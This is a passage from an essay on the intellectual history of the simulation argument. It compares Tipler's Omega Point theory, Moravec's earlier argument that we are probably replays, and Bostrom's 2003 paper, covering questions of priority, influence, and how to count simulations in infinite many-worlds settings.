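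Tipler's belief that all possible histories are real makes the counting harder, because people who never lived in our history are originals in another. Suppose there were a thousand possible histories. If future minds emulated each one only once in total, emulated and original histories would be equal in number, and the emulated fraction would fall back to a half. But if all thousand histories led to an Omega Point, and the minds at each one emulated all thousand, there would be a million emulated histories and a thousand originals. The emulated fraction would then be 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.

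The histories are also not equally likely. Tipler accepted in 1989 that some real histories lead to our present without Julius Caesar having existed. In those histories, every book and monument recording him is false. This did not worry him, because quantum mechanics makes it extremely unlikely that we are in one. But future minds that emulated every history once would run each history with false records as often as each one with accurate records. If we were probably inside such an emulation, we would have less reason to trust our records, including the scientific evidence that led us to expect emulations.

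Bostrom answers a similar objection by arguing that if we are not simulated, our evidence about computers is good and the argument works, and if we are, the third proposition is true anyway. This answer defends Bostrom's conclusion but does not help Tipler, who also needs to know what kind of universe the computers are in and how their owners will treat us.

### When the numbers are infinite

Bostrom's 2003 paper sets infinite worlds aside, and Bostrom and Kulczycki assume that everything is finite. Tipler can't do the same, because he holds that an actual infinity of people could be resurrected before the end of time. A single history contains a finite number of original human lives, so if the replays never stopped, the fraction of lives that are simulated would approach one. But Tipler's many-worlds view includes infinitely many histories, and therefore infinitely many original lives. The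 ratio of one infinite number to another is undefined.

Tipler uses Hilbert's Hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms, to show that there would be space for everyone. Even when the hotel is full, it can take infinitely many new guests if each existing guest moves to the room with twice their room number. The same kind of rearrangement makes the fraction of people who are emulations meaningless. We could list everyone in a repeating pattern of one original and one emulation and get a half, or list the same people in a repeating pattern of one original and nine emulations and get nine tenths.

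Bostrom proposes measuring density instead. We pick a point in space and time, draw a sphere around it, and work out what fraction of the observations inside are of the kind we are interested in. Then we let the sphere grow without limit and find the value the fraction approaches. If we might be simulated, the starting point is the location of the computer that ultimately runs our simulation, and the sphere grows through the world that contains that computer.

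This does not work as it stands for Tipler's universe, which has a finite volume and ends after a finite time. The sphere can grow only until it contains everything, and by then it contains an infinite number of observations, nearly all of them close to the end. We could instead count everyone who has lived up to some moment before the end, then move that moment ever closer to the end. In a single history with endless replays, the simulated fraction would again approach one. With infinitely many histories, we would also need a rule for weighting them, which Bostrom's method does not provide.

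## The evidence of influence and what commentators have said

Tipler first asked whether we might be emulations fourteen years before Bostrom published his argument. No known document shows that Bostrom took the idea from him, though Bostrom did know the Omega Point theory. Hans Moravec had also already published something much closer to the simulation argument than anything Tipler wrote.

### What Bostrom cited

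In the notes to the 2003 paper, Bostrom cites Moravec, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as authors who think we may be able to build conscious machines within decades. He cites Moravec again for the speed of the brain, and an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury for the planet-sized computer. He does not cite Tipler or thank him in the acknowledgements.

Bostrom could have cited Tipler in two places in his paper on the simulation argument. He mentions the Bekenstein bound, which Tipler had used to show that the number of possible people is finite, but refers readers to Bekenstein's work. Near the end, he compares simulators to gods and suggests that there might be an afterlife, without citing anyone. When he returned to religion in his 2025 FAQ, he cited two recent papers on natural evil but not Tipler.

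Bostrom wrote the first draft of the paper in May 2001 and revised it that November. The revised draft's reference list has two books by Moravec and none by Tipler. In its abstract, he describes the belief that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor-simulations as a "transhumanist dogma". (Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.) In 2003 he called it simply a belief. The earlier wording suggests that he saw the prediction as common among transhumanists rather than as his own. He argued that they could not hold it unless they were living in a simulation themselves. Moravec and Tipler had both published versions of the prediction, but Bostrom doesn't say whose he had in mind.

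### What Bostrom knew of Tipler

Bostrom discusses Tipler in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), his book on how the need for an observer skews our evidence. He considers the final anthropic principle, which Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow proposed in 1986, to be pure speculation. According to this principle, intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out. Bostrom then summarises the Omega Point theory, including the idea that people running as simulations on a computer in the collapsing universe could have an eternity of subjective time. He adds that the theory will be refuted if the universe turns out not to collapse.

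Bostrom's book shows that he knew before his paper came out that Tipler expected simulated people at the end of time. But the book appeared a year after the paper's first draft, so it doesn't prove that he knew this when he thought of the argument. He also doesn't mention in the book that Tipler had asked whether we are simulated ourselves.

Bostrom also includes *The Physics of Immortality* in the reading list on his simulation-argument website. He puts it in the part on the technology needed for realistic simulations, next to works on nanotechnology and the physical limits of computers. This suggests that he values Tipler as a writer on computing power and not as a forerunner of the simulation argument. That part also includes Bostrom's own *Superintelligence* (2014), so a book's presence there is weak evidence that he had read it by 2001.

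Bostrom could easily have come across Tipler's ideas earlier. In August 1998 a reader of the Extropians' mailing list, a transhumanist forum, asked for a summary of Tipler's book *The Physics of Immortality*. Anders Sandberg (1998), whose study of giant computers Bostrom cites in both versions of his paper, replied that the physics of the Omega Point was fairly well accepted, apart from "technical" doubts about steps such as colonising the whole universe. Transhumanists were discussing Tipler's theory three years before Bostrom's draft, but this doesn't show that they were interested in whether we ourselves live in a simulation.

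### Bostrom's account of the origin

Bostrom says in the FAQ that the argument came from combining two subjects. For his doctorate he had studied self-locating belief, which concerns what people should believe about who and where they are. He had separately spent years thinking about what future technology could do. Once he had both, he says, the argument was "only one inferential step away".

For a couple of years Bostrom tried a rudimentary version of the simulation argument on colleagues during coffee breaks at conferences. They found it mildly interesting and moved on to other topics. Then one evening, while he was a lecturer at Yale, he realised on his way to the gym that he could make the argument rigorous. By the end of his workout he had its structure, and he went to his office to write it up. He had told nearly the same story in 2008, and the opening post of *How did Nick Bostrom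 come up with the "Simulation argument"?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes that version at length. He doesn't name Moravec or Tipler in either account.

Bostrom's account fits his publications. The bland indifference principle is a special case of a stronger principle that he had already defended in his work on self-locating belief, and neither Moravec nor Tipler offers anything like that defence. But his account explains the finished argument better than it explains the rudimentary coffee-break version. He doesn't say what that version contained or whether anything he had read suggested it, and a rudimentary version of the argument was already in print.

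### Moravec's earlier argument

Moravec had proposed simulating the dead in *Mind Children* (1988). Steinhart (2012) describes the proposal in *Digital Theology*, a philosopher's survey of religious ideas inspired by computers. A future computer, perhaps made from a neutron star, would gather the traces that past people had left in the world and use them to reconstruct those people in a simulation. Visitors from outside could download their minds into simulated bodies and upload themselves again afterwards. The operators might also bring some of the simulated people into their own world.

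Four years later, Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) applied the idea to us. Moravec expects intelligent machines to spread through space and turn all the matter they occupy into computers, and he estimates how much those computers could hold. Storing a human being and their immediate surroundings might take 10^18 bits, so a city of a million people would take 10^24. The solar system contains about 10^56 atoms. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, it could hold 10^54 bits, enough for 10^30 cities.

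The minds living in these computers would be as far above us as we are above bacteria, but Moravec supposes that they would sometimes think about the human past, just as people sometimes think about bacteria. A powerful enough mind could remember a person in such detail that the person would be alive in the memory. Even if the machines spent only an infinitesimal fraction of their energy on this, they would replay our entire history many times, in many variations. He concludes that the present moment "almost certainly is" one of these replays, and most likely "a complete fabrication that never happened physically".

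Bostrom likewise argues that posthumans could run a huge number of ancestor-simulations with a tiny fraction of their resources. In Bostrom's notation, f_P is the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, and f_I is the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations. Moravec assumes that neither is close to zero, so the fraction of people like us who are simulated comes out close to one. He doesn't consider that civilisations like ours might nearly always die out first, or that their successors might have no interest in us. He therefore accepts the simulation hypothesis, while Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three propositions is true.

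Moravec repeated the argument in a 1995 *Wired* interview with the writer Charles Platt. Elon University's database of predictions reproduces the passage. This time the machines recreate human society by tracing the movements of atoms backwards in time, and they use data compression to leave out unimportant details, much as Bostrom's simulators do. When Platt suggests that our own reality could then be a simulation, Moravec replies "Of course". He says the robots will recreate us any number of times, while the original world exists "at most, only once", so we are much more likely to be in a simulation. Platt adds that the human race is almost certainly extinct, but that depends on Moravec's separate prediction that robots will replace us, not on the number of copies.

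### Whether Bostrom borrowed from Moravec

In 2007 Platt complained that Bostrom was getting attention for an old idea. In a comment in Boing Boing's *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation*, he wrote that Moravec had proposed "exactly the same concept" in the 1990s, including the reasoning from many copies and a single original. He said he was not accusing Bostrom of copying it. Platt is right about the copies, but he overlooks the other two propositions in Bostrom's argument, which Bostrom leaves open. Moravec had told Platt that the chance of things being as they seem was "essentially negligible".

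On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Pablo suggested an innocent explanation in *How did Nick Bostrom come up with the "Simulation argument"?*. Bostrom knew Moravec's work well, so he might have read the idea, forgotten it and later taken it for his own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. The original poster searched *Mind Children* for "simulation" and found nothing explicit about our living in one. The poster thought it quite likely that Bostrom had never seen the *Wired* interview, but still found his account of the argument's origin misleading because it leaves Moravec out.

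Neither of them mentions Moravec's essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which is more important than the interview because Bostrom includes it in his reading list. It was also easy for a transhumanist to find, since *Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine, printed it in March 1993, eight years before Bostrom's draft. If Bostrom read it in the 1990s, Pablo's explanation is plausible. If he added it to the list after readers pointed it out, he may have reached the idea independently. That would not be surprising, because anyone who expects a great many simulations of people like us only has to ask how many there would be for each original.

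Moravec therefore has priority for the counting step, whether or not Bostrom learned it from him. Neither Platt nor the people on the forum claim this priority for Tipler.

### Moravec and Tipler

Moravec and Tipler knew each other's work. Tipler took his figure for the speed of the brain from Moravec, and in *From 2100 to the End of Time* he uses Moravec's phrase "our mind children" for the intelligent machines that will settle the galaxy. Steinhart goes further, saying that Tipler "follows Moravec" in his view of persons. Both men think that a person is a pattern, that the soul is the mathematical form of the body, and that we could become immortal if better bodies took on the same form. Steinhart cites similar passages in their books, which are clearer evidence of agreement than of borrowing.

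Tipler later influenced Moravec in turn. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) names *The Physics of Immortality* and summarises the Omega Point theory, which he considers consistent with his own picture of the future. He asks what makes our universe real when so many others are possible, and reports Tipler and Barrow's answer that a mind at the end of time brings our universe into existence by contemplating its whole past. His earlier *Pigs in Cyberspace*, in which he counted copies, doesn't mention Tipler.

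Moravec's 1998 essay does not count simulations, and its philosophy leaves little room for doing so. He argues that any physical process, suitably decoded, can be read as a simulation of any world, so even the jostling of atoms in a rock could be read as a conscious mind. In his view, all possible worlds already exist as mathematical objects, and a computer that runs one only lets outsiders see it. If so, the number of times that future machines run our history has no bearing on how likely we are to be simulated. Tipler had made copies impossible to count by treating a universe and all its emulations as one thing, and Moravec's new view had much the same effect on his own earlier argument.

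Moravec's essay may also have brought Tipler's theory to Bostrom's attention. It refers to "this book", which suggests that Moravec wrote it for his 1999 book *Robot*. If he did, Bostrom, who cites *Robot* in both versions of his paper, could have read about the Omega Point there without reading Tipler. He would have found the idea of a mind that recreates the past, but not Tipler's question of whether we are in a simulation now.

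### Comparisons of Tipler and Bostrom

Few writers have compared Tipler and Bostrom directly, and most of the comparisons are brief. In *On the untenable simulation argument*, a half-comic essay from a science fiction club, Henriksson (2012) says that Bostrom "followed Tipler" in assuming that posthumans would have almost infinite computing power. Henriksson gives no evidence for this claim, and Bostrom's figures for computing power are finite.

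There are better reasons to doubt that Tipler's theory has much to do with Bostrom's argument. One is that Tipler's method needs vastly more computation. Another is that Bostrom imagines a civilisation simulating its own past, so we can estimate how many simulations there are by asking what civilisations like ours will go on to do. If the simulators create people who have no place in their history, we would have to estimate how often any advanced civilisation happens to create someone like us, which is much harder.

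This difference is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom's ancestor-simulations don't have to recreate the dead as they were. If they did, his argument would be in doubt, since no one may ever be able to recover enough information to do that. Invented people would be enough, provided that they lived recognisably human lives, and Tipler's catalogue would contain a great many such people.

Steinhart makes the most careful comparison, although his subject is life after death, not the odds that we are simulated. He distinguishes four ways computers might make people immortal. One is Tipler's brute-force resurrection. Another is "promotion", which he finds in both Moravec and Bostrom. In promotion, whoever runs our universe keeps a record of each of us and gives some of us new bodies in the world outside. This is possible only if we are already living in a simulation, whereas Tipler's resurrection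 could happen even if we are not.

Steinhart thinks promotion has the better prospects. He thinks a computer that could emulate every possible person is extremely unlikely to exist, but he keeps an open mind about whether we are simulated. He also thinks Tipler's method would not bring anyone back. The computer would create every possible human being without using information from any original, so it would create the same person even if the original had never lived. Because nothing passes from the dead person to the new one, the new one is not even a copy. Tipler replies that an exact likeness is enough. A promoted person, by contrast, comes from a record of the original. Steinhart compares this to a teleporter that scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds another elsewhere, and he notes that philosophers in a 2009 survey were evenly split on whether the traveller would survive.

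His objection applies only to the brute-force method. Tipler's other method reconstructs the dead from old light, so information would pass from the original to the copy, as it does in promotion.

Steinhart knew Tipler's book well and cites him throughout the paper, but he credits the idea that we may already be simulated to Moravec's 1992 essay and Bostrom's 2003 paper, not to Tipler.

Steinhart does draw on Bostrom to help Tipler explain why the minds of the far future should be kind to us. He thinks their benevolence becomes more credible if, like Bostrom's simulators, they have to worry that they are being simulated themselves. But fear of punishment by their own simulators would mainly give them a reason to treat people well after emulating them. They could avoid the risk of mistreating the dead by never emulating them.
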